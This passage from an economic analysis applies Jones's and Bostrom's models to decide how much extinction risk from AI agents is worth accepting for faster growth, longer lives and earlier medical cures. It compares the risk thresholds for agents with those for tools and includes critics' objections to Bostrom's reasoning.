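These thresholds assume that a catastrophe is equally likely no matter how productive the agents are. They vary so much with the severity of the catastrophe that we cannot decide whether a restriction is worthwhile from the growth estimate alone. A one-in-four risk of a deep recession could be acceptable to someone who might reject even a one-in-a-hundred risk of civilization collapsing.

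### Growth and the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, who also worked on the weak-links model, treats extinction as a finite loss in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by giving death a value of zero and life today a positive value. Under logarithmic utility, a large risk can therefore be acceptable in his model, while no risk is acceptable in Sytsma's.

In Jones's simplest model, society decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of killing everyone. It should continue as long as:

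annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ extra annual growth

In the United States, a year of life is valued at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption a year, which is less than the 10% benefit, so using the AI is worthwhile. As people become richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption, and society should stop using the AI when the value of a year reaches ten times annual consumption.

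With logarithmic utility, society in Jones's model should stop using the AI after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss starts at 12%, above the 10% annual growth in consumption, and society should never use the AI. Jones chose these risk levels only as illustrations.

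The same rule can apply to the difference between agents and tools. Sytsma's average advantage of 3.8 points a year would justify an extra extinction risk of at most 0.63% a year at today's standard of living (3.8 ÷ 6). The median advantage of 2.6 points would justify at most 0.43%. These limits would fall as people became richer.

Longer lives could justify much more risk than higher consumption could. In a second model, Jones considers a single risk when society adopts AI. With γ at 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%. If lives stayed the same length, even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because a very rich person gains little from becoming richer.

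For an agent restriction, it matters whether tools could deliver those longer lives. Jones does not ask this, but his equations can be used to calculate the answer by giving the economy without agents a lower death rate too:

| Source of the lower death rate | Acceptable risk, γ = 2 | Acceptable risk, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Agents only | 29% | 26.5% |
| Tools achieve half the reduction, agents the rest | 18.5% | 15.8% |
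| Tools achieve all of it | 4.3% | 1.6% |

If tools alone can halve the death rate, agents add only consumption, and the acceptable risk falls from 29% to about 4%. The medical value of tools can therefore matter more to the decision about whether to build agents than trillions of dollars of extra output.

### The cost of delay in lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that caution about advanced AI also leads to deaths. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and compares superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to a dangerous operation for a patient who will otherwise die.

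His simplest calculation considers only people alive now, who have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching it would increase their expected lifespan if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 42 years. If it could extend the remaining 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

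These figures compare superintelligence with no superintelligence, whereas an agent restriction would still allow tools such as medical AI that answers questions. If people had 55 years left with tools alone and 60 with agents, agents would be worth a risk of at most 8% (1 − 55/60). If only agents could deliver the 1,400 years, the limit would remain above 95%. The argument therefore depends on whether stopping ageing requires agents, and nobody knows whether either kind of AI can stop it.

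A restriction on agents would also cause far fewer deaths than the 62 million that occur each year, because it could add only those that agents would have prevented by bringing cures sooner. In the drug timetable in the section on medicine, agents shortened development by 16 months. If they did the same for cures for diseases that cause 10% of all deaths, and every cure reached all patients at once, a ban on agents would cause about 8 million deaths. A rule requiring human approval of the agents' work would cause about a million if it lost only two of those 16 months, or about 7 million fewer than a ban.

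Sytsma estimates that letting agents start multiplying one year earlier would be worth about 60% of 2025 GDP at the median, with most simulations between 20% and 380%. But the formula moves the whole economy forward by a year from that point, so it also counts ordinary growth. By the same method, an economy growing at a steady 2% without agents would gain about 20% of GDP, so perhaps a third of the median figure is unrelated to agents.

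When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, he finds that waiting is often worthwhile, typically for a few years at most. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers learn most about safety once they can study the actual system. Houlden, who extended the model from Jones's *‘The AI Dilemma’*, also considered pauses and, after correcting an error in 2025, found them worthwhile in some cases where the original results had not.

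Better medicine would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom considers a case in which new treatments cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of dying as waiting less than ten years does now, and most people alive today could expect to live to the end of the delay. He says specialized AI could produce such treatments. A restriction that still allowed medical prediction systems could therefore reduce the harm from the delay it causes.

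Critics object to what Bostrom leaves out. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of argument for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complains that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the paper's narrow viewpoint as a complete account of ethics, and is examining one part of a complicated question at a time.

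Counting future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. Jones tested this by giving the future much more weight in a scenario where AI makes consumption infinite. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not extend lives, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer.
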